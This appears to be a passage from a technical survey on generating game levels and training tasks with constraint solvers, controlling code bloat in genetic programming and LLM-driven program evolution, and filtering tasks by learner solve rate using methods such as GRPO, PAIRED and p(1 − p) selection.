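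Smith and Mateas tested the approach by rebuilding an existing evolutionary generator of "chromatic mazes". These mazes have coloured squares instead of walls, and the player can step only between squares whose colours match or are adjacent on a six-colour wheel. On a 6 by 6 grid, generating and drawing one maze with a shortest solution of 20 to 35 steps took a quarter of a second. Generating 10,000 different ones took one second, so most of the time for a single maze was start-up time. The solver found a maze with the longest possible solution, 35 steps, in 2.5 seconds.

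A larger grid was much harder. There are about 10^343 ways to colour a 21 by 21 grid, compared with about 10^28 for a 6 by 6 grid. Smith and Mateas asked for longer and longer solutions on the larger grid and had reached 114 steps after two hours. The evolutionary generator had produced a maze with a 292-step solution, but its running time was not reported. Solvers do best when any of many acceptable levels will do, and struggle when only a handful of candidates in a huge space qualify, as in a search for the best one.

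The rules also don't determine how often each kind of valid level appears, so a solver could return thousands of mazes that differ in only a few squares. *You-Only-Randomize-Once* (2024) lets the designer control such statistics by changing the order in which the solver makes its decisions.

### When every solution has to teach the lesson

The solver can guarantee that a level is solvable by choosing the level and a solution to it together. Nelson and Smith's textbook chapter *ASP with applications to mazes and levels* does this for dungeons in which the player has to carry a gem to an altar before leaving. The solver picks the walls, the positions of the gem and the altar, and the squares that the player visits at each stage.

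They also show that this approach is limited, because a condition on the chosen solution doesn't constrain the other solutions players might find. Suppose the designer wants the player to explore, and requires the chosen solution to visit at least ten squares at each stage. The solver can satisfy this requirement with a wandering route through a dungeon that also has a direct route, and players can take the direct one.

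In *Quantifying over Play*, Smith, Butler and Popović (2013) ran into this problem with Refraction, a puzzle game that teaches fractions. The player places pieces on a grid to guide laser beams from sources to targets. Some pieces split a beam into equal parts, others combine beams, and each target needs a beam of a certain power.

One level was supposed to teach that 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/12. Its designer added two sources of 1/6 as a trap for players who add the denominators as well as the numerators and so think that 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12. But 2/12 equals 1/6, so a player could direct one of the 1/6 beams at the target and finish the level without adding anything. The team noticed this only much later.

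The team therefore needed puzzles with at least one solution and no shortcuts. In symbols, they wanted a puzzle p and a solution s such that:

Solves(s, p), and for every t: if Solves(t, p), then Concept(t, p)

Here t stands for any arrangement of the pieces, and Concept(t, p) means that the arrangement uses the idea that the level should teach.

The part about every t makes the problem harder. Suppose a puzzle has ten movable pieces, and each can go on any of 100 squares or stay in the tray. Ignoring overlaps, that gives about 10^20 arrangements. One working arrangement proves that the puzzle is solvable, and a program can check it quickly by tracing the beams. To prove that there are no shortcuts, the program has to show that none of the 10^20 arrangements is one, either by checking them one by one or with arguments that each rule out a large group.

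Computer scientists call problems of the first kind NP and problems of the second kind coNP. Generating a puzzle without shortcuts combines the two, because the program has to search for a puzzle and solve a coNP problem to confirm that the puzzle has no shortcuts. The combined class is called NP^NP, and theorists generally assume it is larger than NP.

Smith and colleagues already had one tool that generated solvable puzzles and another that looked for shortcuts in a finished puzzle. They could have used the second to filter the output of the first, but the rejections would not have changed what the generator produced, so it might have repeated the same flaw thousands of times. If every solvable puzzle could be solved without using the lesson, the generator would have had to go through all of them before reporting failure.

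The new system uses two solvers. Whenever the second finds a shortcut in a puzzle from the first, the first receives a new constraint that excludes other puzzles with the same flaw. On a 2011 laptop, a puzzle that requires a splitter and a combiner took 7 seconds to generate, and one that requires two of each took 19. The slowest example took 152 seconds. It had three sources and three targets, and every solution had to join all the pieces into one network. These are times for single puzzles, so they show that the method is practical but not how long it usually takes.

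The guarantee applies to the concept as the designers defined it, which in these examples meant using certain pieces. A child who tries arrangements at random until the beams fit also uses a splitter and a combiner, but may learn nothing about fractions.

### Repairing levels from a neural network

Rules for what makes a level look human-designed are hard to write. A neural network can learn some of this from examples, but the levels it generates often break rules that are easy to state. *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to generate each level and a solver to correct it.

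Their network was a generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate examples by training against a second network that classifies examples as real or generated. They trained it on 50 human-made levels for a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda*, where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. Fewer than a quarter of the levels it produced were playable. Most of the rest failed because they had the wrong number of players, keys or doors.

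The repair uses a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables have to be whole numbers, together with a cost for the solver to minimise. Each square v has one variable for each type of object, equal to 1 if the object is there and 0 if not. The following equation puts exactly one object on each square, counting empty floor as an object:

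wall_v + floor_v + key_v + door_v + player_v + enemy1_v + enemy2_v + enemy3_v = 1

Reachability is harder to express, because a path can take many different routes. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a flow, like water through pipes. The player's square can supply as much flow as necessary, and the key and the door must each receive one unit. On every other square, as much flows out as flows in. For each pair of neighbouring squares u and v, the flow f(u, v) also has to satisfy:

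f(u, v) + n · block_u ≤ n

Here n is the number of squares in the level, and block_u is 1 if the object on square u blocks movement, in which case the flow out of u must be 0. Otherwise the flow can be as high as n, which is always enough. If walls surround the key, its unit of flow cannot reach it, so the solver has to change the level. The inequality restricts only the flow out of a blocking square, because flow must still be able to enter the door.

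Other constraints require exactly one player, one key and one door, put walls around the edge and limit enemies to less than 60% of the available space. The cost is 1 for moving an object by one square and 10 for deleting it, so the solver prefers small moves and keeps most of what the network drew. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 levels with each method:

| Source of levels | Playable | Playable and unique | Average shortest path from key to door |
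|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 24.3% | 12.9% | not reported |
| Network, then repair | 100% | 85.1% | 8.6 |
| Random tiles, then repair | 100% | 100% | 7.8 |
| Human designers (the examples) | 100% | not reported | 12.5 |

Playability reached 100% after repair almost by definition, because the playability test checked conditions that the solver had already enforced. The share of levels that were both playable and unique rose more than sixfold, so the solver did not turn all the broken levels into the same few valid ones. Human designers tend to put the key far from the door, so the last column measures one aspect of style. By this measure, the network contributed little, because its repaired levels were only slightly closer to the human ones than repaired random tiles were.

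Zhang and colleagues also tried building a simplified solver, which covered only the rules on the numbers of objects, into the network's training. The network then produced 747 unique, playable levels out of 1,000, far more than 129. A network that has learned a constraint still breaks it sometimes, so guaranteeing valid levels requires running a solver after the network.

### Kitchens for a person and a robot

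A repair step can also be part of a larger search. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) generated kitchens for a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup together. They wanted kitchens that lead to different ways of working, such as an even split of the work or one partner doing all of it.

Each kitchen is a grid of 15 by 10 squares with eight types of object, so there are about 10^135 ways to fill it. As before, a network generates a kitchen and a mixed-integer program repairs it. The repaired kitchen must have exactly one human, one robot, and one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving points, with at most six of those last four types combined. Fontaine and colleagues report that most kitchens were unsolvable before the repair but give no percentage.

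A quality-diversity search then looks for inputs to the network that lead to new kinds of teamwork. Because the program repairs every kitchen before simulating it, the search never simulates a kitchen that lacks a pot or has onions behind a wall. It also doesn't need a separate population of infeasible kitchens.

The reachability condition has a gap, which the paper mentions in a footnote. The condition requires a path from the human to the robot and to every important object, so the robot should be able to reach the same objects through the human's starting square. But the flow constraints do not treat the robot or the human as obstacles. If the floor is a single corridor one square wide, the two cannot pass each other, and each may cut the other off from half the kitchen. Fontaine and colleagues found the condition good enough in practice for large kitchens.

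In one experiment, the researchers searched for kitchens where the robot performed badly because it had to guess what its partner was doing. In some, the robot and its simulated human partner got stuck and failed to finish, for example in a narrow corridor in front of the onions. These kitchens were probably solvable, since the paper traces the failures to how the two behaved. When 27 people played with the robot in 12 of the generated kitchens, they resolved such situations quickly by giving way. Even if a task is guaranteed to be solvable, a particular agent may fail to solve it.

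### Local patterns and long waits

*WaveFunctionCollapse*, an algorithm that the game developer Maxim Gumin released in 2016, needs no hand-written rules. The designer supplies a small example image or level, and the algorithm produces a larger one in which every small window, of 3 by 3 squares for instance, also occurs in the example (Karth and Smith, 2017, *WaveFunctionCollapse is Constraint Solving in the Wild*).

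At first, every position could hold any of the example's patterns. The algorithm picks a position with few options left, chooses one pattern for it, and removes from the neighbouring positions any patterns that no longer fit. It repeats this until every position has a pattern. If a position runs out of options, the attempt fails, because the original algorithm never undoes an earlier choice.

Every window of a finished output is certain to match part of the example, but the exit may still be unreachable, because each 3 by 3 window of a sealed maze can look just like part of an open one. *Sturgeon* (Cooper, 2022) therefore combines patterns learned from example levels with a rule that a path must lead from start to goal. It translates both into a single problem for a standard solver, which can undo its choices.

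Cooper chose level sizes that most solvers could complete in about 10 seconds. Generating a *Super Mario Bros.* level of 14 by 24 squares with an extra requirement, such as exactly three question blocks, typically took 2 to 3 seconds. Repairing a smaller broken level, of 14 by 18 squares, took a median of 10.5 minutes and up to 24.8 minutes. Repair is probably slower because it has to find the smallest set of changes, whereas a solver starting from nothing can return any valid level.

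He also requested 36 levels with different combinations of gaps and solid squares, and allowed 10 minutes for each. The solver found levels for 19 requests, ran out of time on seven, and presumably proved that the other ten were impossible. Such a proof is useful to a designer, but after a timeout the designer doesn't know whether the request was impossible or just needed more time.

The time needed to repair a level depends on its constraints as well as its size. Zhang and colleagues' method took 0.13 seconds on average to repair a *Zelda* level and 3.22 seconds to repair a *Pac-Man* level. The *Pac-Man* problem had about ten times as many variables and took 25 times as long, but it also had extra rules, such as a ban on dead ends.

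Repairing industrial layouts can take prohibitively long. In *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata* (2023), generating and repairing one large manufacturing layout took up to 15,746 seconds of processor time, more than four hours. At that rate, a search that repaired 10,000 layouts, the number of kitchens that Fontaine and colleagues evaluated in each experiment, would need about five years of processor time. The paper avoids this by training its generator on small layouts, which are quicker to repair, and then using it to generate the large layout, which has to be repaired only once.

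### Tasks that fit together by type

Tasks for language-model agents rarely have a grid that equations can describe, but some of their structure can still follow strict rules. *JARVISGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) joins short tasks into long ones for agents that operate Android, Windows and Ubuntu devices. People wrote the short tasks and checked that each could be completed within 20 steps and that its automatic test failed before the task was done and passed afterwards.

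Every input and output of a short task has a type, such as "file" or "spreadsheet file". The program may connect an output to an input only if the output's type is the same as the input's type, or more specific. A spreadsheet can go to a task that accepts any file, but an unspecified file cannot go to a task that needs a spreadsheet. This check takes almost no computation, unlike the search for a puzzle without shortcuts.

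It also guarantees much less. Copying a file to a phone and back satisfies the type rule, but few people would want to do that. Chen and colleagues claim only that most of the joined tasks are valid. They had a language model rate 2,000 of them on realism, coherence and whether a test could reliably assess the result, and kept only those with full marks on all three. The rejected tasks included incoherent sequences and tasks with little connection to real needs.

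The type rule also does not cover the final wording, because a language model rewrites the separate instructions as one text. Chen and colleagues checked 50 joined tasks by hand and found 46 fully correct. The other four had imprecise descriptions that could make them ambiguous.

### What the guarantee covers

A solver guarantees only that its output meets the designer's written conditions within the designer's model of the game. The output may still be invalid if the designer left out a condition or the model lacks a feature of the real game.

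People often notice that a condition is missing only when they look at the output. Smith and Mateas describe a generator of small arcade games that sometimes told the player to escape from an area completely surrounded by walls. Once they noticed this, they could exclude all such games with a new rule. They recommend generating a few examples, looking for flaws and forbidding them. Some flaws are harder to forbid, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a level can satisfy all their constraints and still be too difficult to play.

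Gaps between the model and the game are harder to spot, because the output still passes a check against the rules. Cooper's model of movement in the platform game *Super Cat Tales* leaves out the character's speed, so the solver may classify a level as passable even though a jump that is possible in the model falls short in the game.

Steps that run after the solver can also break the guarantee. Smith and Mateas describe a generator of strategy game maps in which the solver places cliffs, bases and oil wells, and other programs then bend and smooth the terrain to make it look natural. They report that these later steps cannot make a map unplayable. If one of them could close a mountain pass, the solver could no longer guarantee that armies can reach each other.

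Some conditions are impractical or impossible to write down for a solver. Smith and Mateas mention beauty, fun and the result of running an arbitrary program. The last matters most when the candidates are programs or come with code that grades answers. To handle these conditions, Smith and Mateas suggest placing the solver inside a larger loop, where it generates candidates that meet every condition it can express, and a simulation or a person then rejects those that fail the others. This later test can make mistakes, so the combined system guarantees only the conditions that the solver enforced.

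## Do size caps stop evolved programs from growing?

A maximum length is one of the few hard constraints on programs that is always quick to check exactly, because it doesn't depend on what the program does when it runs. A constraint solver cannot work that out for an arbitrary program. Users of genetic programming, the evolutionary search for programs, have relied on length limits since the early 1990s because their programs tend to keep growing.

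Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. The formula x·x + 3 has a plus sign at the root, a multiplication sign and the number 3 below it, and two copies of x below the multiplication sign, which makes five nodes. A subtree is a node and everything below it. Crossover swaps a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree of another, and mutation replaces a random subtree with a new one. If crossover swaps the 3 in this formula for a nine-node subtree from another parent, one child has 13 nodes, and the other has eight fewer than that parent.

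Silva and Costa (2009) define bloat as excess code growth without a corresponding improvement in fitness. Bloated programs take longer to run and are harder to read, and the search often stagnates.

### Why programs grow

One explanation for this growth is that useless code protects a program from harmful changes. Adding "x − x" to a formula doesn't change its output, and neither does adding an expression multiplied by "x − x". Suppose a program has 20 active nodes, and a crossover at any of them ruins it. If it also has 20 inactive nodes, half of all crossovers land on those and do no harm. With 60 inactive nodes, three quarters do. Programs with more inactive code therefore have more children that work as well as they do. Nordin and Banzhaf argued in 1995 that evolution favours short solutions when only active code is counted. That fits the protection theory, since crossover is less likely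 to hit a smaller active part.

In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) studied a simulated ant that has to follow a broken trail of food. They argue that programs grow because most behaviours can be produced by far more long programs than short ones. With two-input operations, there are 2 tree shapes with 5 nodes, 42 with 11 nodes and 16,796 with 21. Once improvements become rare, selection mostly keeps children that are as good as their parents, and most programs that perform equally well are long.

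A second study of the ant, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1998), used mutation to create new programs and compared runs with and without selection for fitness. It attributed the growth to selection. All the explanations require selection, so this comparison cannot distinguish between them, but it shows that bloat also occurs without crossover.

Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, examined what crossover contributes. Swapping subtrees moves nodes between programs without creating any, so without selection the average size stays about the same. But the sizes spread out into many tiny programs and a few large ones. For trees with two-input operations, the share of programs with n operations settles at:

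Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) · C(2n+1, n) · (1 − p)^(n+1) · p^n

Here C(2n+1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and p depends only on the average size at the start. In one experiment, populations of 100,000 programs started with 15 nodes per program, and the average was still 14.5 after 500 generations. For a starting size of 15, p is about 0.358, and the formula predicts that 18% of programs have a single node and 40% have five nodes or fewer.

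Tiny programs can rarely solve anything, so selection removes them. If it removed every program of up to five nodes and no others, the rest would average about 23 nodes. Crossover would then spread the sizes around this new average, selection would remove the small programs again, and the programs would keep growing.

Dignum and Poli tested this by penalising programs that had already appeared in the run, which are mostly short because there are few different short programs. Fitness was otherwise constant, so growth could not help preserve good performance, yet the average size rose. Penalising programs that had not appeared before slowed growth considerably in a run with normal selection. They did not establish whether this penalty also led to better programs.

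*The impact of population size on code growth in GP* (Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi, 2008) identifies two weaknesses in this theory. It assumes a population large enough to contain programs of every relevant size, and it does not explain why short programs are unfit. The theory also cannot be the whole explanation if programs grow under mutation alone. The three mechanisms are compatible, and their relative importance probably depends on the problem and on how the search makes new programs.

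### What a cap changes

The best-known limit, from John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, is a maximum depth of 17 for trees produced by crossover. A copy of a parent replaced any child that was deeper.

A depth limit bounds size only loosely. With two-input operations, a limit of 17 levels accepts a full tree of 131,071 nodes but rejects a thin 18-level tree of 35 nodes. Limiting the number of nodes avoids this problem.

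No program can exceed either kind of limit, but a limit can also change the sizes of the programs below it. Dignum and Poli first ran the ant problem with constant fitness and limits of 25, 50 and 100 nodes. Short programs were even more common than without a limit, probably because the limit removes children that gained a lot of code but keeps those that lost it.

The next experiments added selection. Programs had to tell whether an even number of four inputs were on, with size limits from 75 to 150 nodes. If selection removes short programs, a limit that creates more of them should speed up growth. During the first 10 or 15 generations, the most common program length did rise faster with a limit than without one, and tighter limits had a stronger effect.

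This result is an average over 100 runs and concerns only the most common program length. It does not establish that the population as a whole uses more memory or computing time in those generations. Dignum and Poli suggest that nobody had noticed the effect before because researchers almost never report the most common length. They recommend leaving the size limit off at first and applying it once the average program size passes a threshold.

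Other designs move the limit during the run. Silva and Costa raise or lower it depending on the best solution found so far, so programs can be larger if size has proved useful. *Evolutionary thoughts* (2025), which combines evolution with language models, similarly caps program length at the length of the best current program plus some slack. If several programs are equally accurate, the cap is based on the shortest, so it can tighten when the search finds a shorter program that works as well.

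A fixed cap limits program size but doesn't remove the cause of growth. Longer programs still have more surviving descendants, so programs grow until they reach the cap. This is enough to protect a computer's memory, much as the cap on spawners did in *Talakat*, but it is less helpful for getting short, readable programs. Nobody knows in advance how long a good program has to be, so the cap has to be generous, and evolution usually fills the extra space with useless code.

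### Charging for length

Parsimony pressure subtracts a charge for every node from a program's fitness:

f′ = f − c · l

Here f is the ordinary fitness, l is the length and c is the penalty per node. As with other penalties, c is hard to set. Poli and McPhee derived the value of c that keeps the average length steady.

Suppose that a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. In a population of N programs with mean fitness f̄, a program with fitness f then supplies a share f/(N · f̄) of the parents. Weighting each length by this share gives the expected mean length of the parents, which differs from the population's current mean by:

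Cov(l, f) / f̄

The covariance Cov(l, f) is the average of (l − l̄)(f − f̄), where l̄ is the mean length. It is positive if longer programs tend to be fitter. Crossover doesn't change the average size, so the children have the same expected mean length as their parents. Whichever explanation of bloat is right, growth in such a system has to come from a positive covariance between length and fitness. The charge should therefore make that covariance zero:

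Cov(l, f − c · l) = Cov(l, f) − c · Var(l) = 0, so c = Cov(l, f) / Var(l)

Take four programs with lengths 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitnesses 5, 6, 8 and 9. The mean length is 25 and the mean fitness is 7.

| Length | Fitness | Product of the two deviations | Squared deviation of length | Fitness − 0.14 × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | (−15) × (−2) = 30 | 225 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 6 | (−5) × (−1) = 5 | 25 | 3.2 |
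| 30 | 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 9 | 15 × 2 = 30 | 225 | 3.4 |

The covariance is the average of the products, 17.5, and the variance is the average of the squared deviations, 125, so c = 17.5/125 = 0.14. With the original fitnesses, the expected mean length of the parents is 27.5, an increase of 17.5/7 = 2.5 nodes in one generation. With the adjusted fitnesses, it is exactly 25, because adjusted fitness and length no longer vary together.

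Under this control, the fittest program, which has 40 nodes, drops to third place, behind one with 10 nodes and a fitness of only 5. If the task needs long programs, holding the average size at 25 nodes will slow the search.

The right length penalty also changes with the population, so the search has to recalculate c in every generation. The optimisation software HeuristicLab implements a more general formula, c = Cov(l, f)/Cov(l, l^k), for a penalty that grows with the k-th power of length; setting k = 1 gives the formula above. The calculation is exact only when parents are chosen in proportion to fitness, and even then only on average, so the mean length in a small population will still fluctuate.

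It also controls only the mean program size, so a program of 1,000 nodes can survive if it is good enough. A system that cannot run such a program still needs a cap.

### Ties, random discards and quotas

Lexicographic parsimony selects the fitter of two programs or, if they are equally fit, the shorter one. There is no size penalty to set, and a better program never loses to a worse one because of its size. But length only matters when programs tie, so the method would change nothing in the example above, where all four fitnesses differ. It suits tasks with whole-number scores, such as counting the food an ant has eaten, better than fitting a formula to data, where two programs rarely have exactly the same error.

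The Tarpeian method, which Poli proposed in 2003, randomly throws out some of the programs that are longer than average before they are evaluated. In the example, the programs with 30 and 40 nodes are at risk. In a large population with the same mix of programs, discarding each long one with a probability of 40% would keep the mean length of the parents at about 25:

(10·5 + 20·6 + 0.6·(30·8 + 40·9)) / (5 + 6 + 0.6·(8 + 9)) = 530 / 21.2 = 25

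This also saves a fifth of the evaluations, since half of the programs are long and 40% of those are never run. However, the method is as likely to discard a good long program as a bad one. A cap that rejected every program over 25 nodes would save more evaluations, but it would always reject the two best programs.

Operator equalisation controls the whole distribution of program lengths instead of the mean. The designer sets a quota for each range of lengths, and a new program enters the population only if its range has room. This limits the number of tiny programs as well as long ones, so it acts directly on the imbalance that crossover creates. Dignum, who introduced the technique in a doctoral thesis, reports that it can improve the performance of genetic programming.

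Sean Luke and Liviu Panait compared nine methods in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (2006), including lexicographic parsimony and the Tarpeian method. They added each method to a depth limit and tested it on four standard problems. Combining a depth limit with a method that penalizes size generally worked better than using either alone, though each method's performance varied by problem. The combination makes sense because a cap stops the occasional giant program, while penalizing size reduces the advantage of being long.

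### When a language model writes the changes

In many recent systems, a language model rewrites the programs, replacing random crossover and mutation. The model can remove useless code if asked to, and it does not cut programs at random points, so the classical explanations of bloat may not apply.

Code often grows despite size caps. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed algorithms that language models had written for three kinds of optimisation problem. The models tended to write more complex code with repeated prompting, and this sometimes made the algorithms worse. Simpler code did better on the travelling salesperson problem, where the aim is to find the shortest round trip.

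*LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much bloat control helps. It used language models to evolve selection operators, which are code that chooses parents in a search for formulas that fit data. To control bloat, the prompt asked for at most 30 lines, and a survival rule disadvantaged any operator if another performed at least as well with no more code, especially if the two had similar code. Each run lasted 20 generations with 20 operators. The table compares versions that differ only in bloat control. The score measures how well the resulting formulas fit, with 1 for a perfect fit.

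| Model and prompt | Lines of code without control | Lines of code with control | Score without control | Score with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with expert advice | 80 | 43 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with expert advice | 124 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advice | 222 | 41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no advice | 211 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Bloat control cut program length by 46% to 83% and left the score almost unchanged, so most of the extra code was useless. These figures are based on medians of three runs, except that only one run of GPT-4.1 Mini without advice or control finished within 24 hours. The exact lengths are uncertain, but bloat control shortened the programs in all four comparisons.

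Even with control, every median length was above the 30 lines that the prompt allowed. The limit was only a request, and a program could have enforced it by counting the lines and rejecting longer operators, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that. They also did not test the request and the survival rule separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Asking for simpler code seems to help in some designs. *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of evolving optimisation algorithms, with five runs of 100 algorithms for each. The best one kept a single algorithm at a time and used two prompts, one to refine and simplify it and one to write a new algorithm. It avoided bloat, whereas the code in other versions often grew without a proportional gain. The simplification prompt doesn't fully explain this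 result, because another version used the same two prompts with a population of four, without always keeping the best algorithm, and did worse.

In other systems there is little growth to control. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs across four systems, with 100 rounds of changes in each run. On mathematical tasks, the best program was a median of 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On programming contest tasks, which started from large programs, the length hardly changed. Some of the growth on the mathematical tasks may have been useful, because the scores improved too. The study tracked only the best program so far, so the rest of the population may have grown differently.

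The runs also wasted effort restoring deleted code. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. A length limit does not prevent this, because a program can stay the same size while the model deletes and restores the same code.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, found similar repetition without any selection. They had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and counted the different structures, ignoring details such as whether a program turned left or right. In the main experiment, half of the sequences produced no more than about 10 structures. Random subtree mutation produced about 143, even though a depth limit of four kept its programs from growing. This makes Langdon and Poli's explanation less convincing for language models, since it assumes that a search drifts towards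 long programs because there are so many of them. A model's tendency to add code rather than remove it is a more likely cause of growth, but Gurkan and colleagues did not report how program length changed.

Designers have also begun to make length an explicit target. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) picks a measurable feature of the code and tells the model to increase or decrease it. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (October 2026) evolves the written instructions for a coding agent so that its code becomes shorter. It penalizes instructions that make the agent's code correct less often than it is without them. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the search favors shorter code and the penalty protects correctness. If the penalty is too small, the best-scoring instructions could make the agent leave out necessary code.

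The result also depends on the unit of length. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* counts characters, which closely track the compute needed to generate the code, but a model can save characters by giving variables short, cryptic names. Zhang and colleagues count lines so that the length of names matters less, but a model can then put more on each line. Under either limit, a strong search may find code that is shorter by that measure but no simpler to read or run.

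## How are impossible and trivial tasks filtered out?

Most systems measure how hard a task is for a particular learner by letting the learner attempt it several times, because difficulty can't be checked by counting lines, as a length limit can. They discard the task if the learner always fails or always succeeds, or if the solve rate is outside a chosen range. POET's score limits and AC/DC's rule for unsolved tasks are versions of this test.

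### Why a learner needs both successes and failures

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely and behaviour that earned a low one less likely. Many language models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

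Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, and training neither encourages nor discourages any attempt. *LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) shows that under most existing methods, the model learns nothing from questions it always or never answers correctly.

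Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, score tasks between impossible and trivial by p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. The chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from is p, and 1 − p is how far the solve rate can still rise. The score is zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.05 it is 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum. The score is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is.

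A solve rate of one half is less special in GRPO than this formula suggests. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE* that the squares of the Aᵢ always add up to the number of attempts, provided the rewards differ. A lone success therefore gets a large Aᵢ, which makes up for its rarity. The chance that a group of attempts contains both successes and failures matters more. For eight attempts, this chance is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 34% for p = 0.05, 83% for p = 0.2 and 99% for p = 0.5. This favours accepting a fairly wide range of solve rates over aiming for exactly one half.

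### Regret as a built-in filter

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the generator a goal that impossible tasks do not serve. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. One builds mazes, one steers the robot that the designers want to train (the learner), and one steers a second robot, the antagonist. The maze builder's reward is the regret:

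regret = U(antagonist) − U(learner)

U is the total reward a robot earns in the maze. As in ACCEL, regret is about zero in both sealed and trivial mazes, here because the two robots earn about the same reward. The builder does well only with mazes that the antagonist solves and the learner does not. If a faster solution earns more, the builder's best choice is the easiest maze that the learner still fails, because the antagonist scores highest there. Once the learner can solve such mazes, the builder has to make harder ones.

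Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random mazes and with a builder rewarded only for the learner's failures, which tended to put the goal out of reach. On an unseen labyrinth, learners trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained with the failure-rewarded builder and none for those trained on random mazes. On another hard maze, the PAIRED learners succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

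The PAIRED builder can still produce a sealed maze, and the robots still spend time in it, so regret is not a hard constraint. It only removes the builder's reason to keep producing such mazes. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the builder and the antagonist together, and the learner on its own, reach their best possible strategies, the learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret. If rewards also separate success clearly from failure, and some strategy can solve every solvable maze, the learner then solves them all. Real training may never reach these strategies.

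### How estimates of regret go wrong

Designers can only estimate true regret, because for most levels nobody knows how well the best possible player would do. PAIRED estimates it as the antagonist's best result over several attempts minus the learner's average. If the antagonist cannot yet solve a hard maze, the estimate is zero, the same as for a sealed maze. PAIRED's builder also tended to make mazes that were too similar. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports changes that let PAIRED match rival methods.

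Those rivals had no trained builder. They created levels at random or, like ACCEL, by mutation, and stored the ones with the highest estimated regret. One common estimate is the learner's best score so far on a level minus the score its own network predicts. If the learner always scores 1 on an easy level but the network predicts 0.7, the estimate is 0.3, although the true regret is zero. On a solvable level that the learner has never solved, the best score so far is 0, so the estimate is zero or less, although the true regret is close to 1.

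Rutherford and colleagues found that such errors were common. On average, the learner already solved the levels stored by four versions of these methods 84% to 97% of the time, and the average value of p(1 − p) was only 0.01 or 0.02. Most of the training went into levels the learner had already mastered instead of levels at the edge of its ability, which the methods were supposed to find. The researchers suspect that the network predicts scores poorly because the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings.

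### Choosing levels by p(1 − p)

Rutherford and colleagues propose an alternative, Sampling for Learnability, which measures the solve rate directly. In their simulator of a wheeled robot, the method runs the robot on 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each and keeps the 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. It trains the robot on these levels for 50 updates, then repeats the selection. The selected levels had an average solve rate of 59%.

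This selection takes more simulation than the training itself, with 10 million steps per round to choose the levels and about 6.6 million to train on them. Rutherford and colleagues used a very fast simulator and reduced the number of training updates so that the total computing time matched ACCEL's. They then tested each trained robot on 10,000 random, solvable levels. All the methods did about equally well on average, but the new method did clearly better on the levels where each robot did worst.

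Rutherford and colleagues also selected levels by the failure rate, 1 − p. When they first excluded all unsolvable levels, this did as well as selecting by p(1 − p). Without the exclusion it did badly, because it filled the training set with unsolvable levels. This comparison suggests that a designer who can check solvability exactly can pick the levels on which the learner fails most. The factor p is useful when no such check exists, but it also gives a score of zero to every solvable level that the learner has not solved yet. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection and trains a classifier to estimate which tasks are feasible.

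Later results are mixed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted p(1 − p) to select its levels. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that p(1 − p) did poorly once they added a key and a locked door to the mazes. Only a few random mazes require the robot to fetch the key. They suggest that the final outcome of an attempt carries too little information to pick out these mazes.

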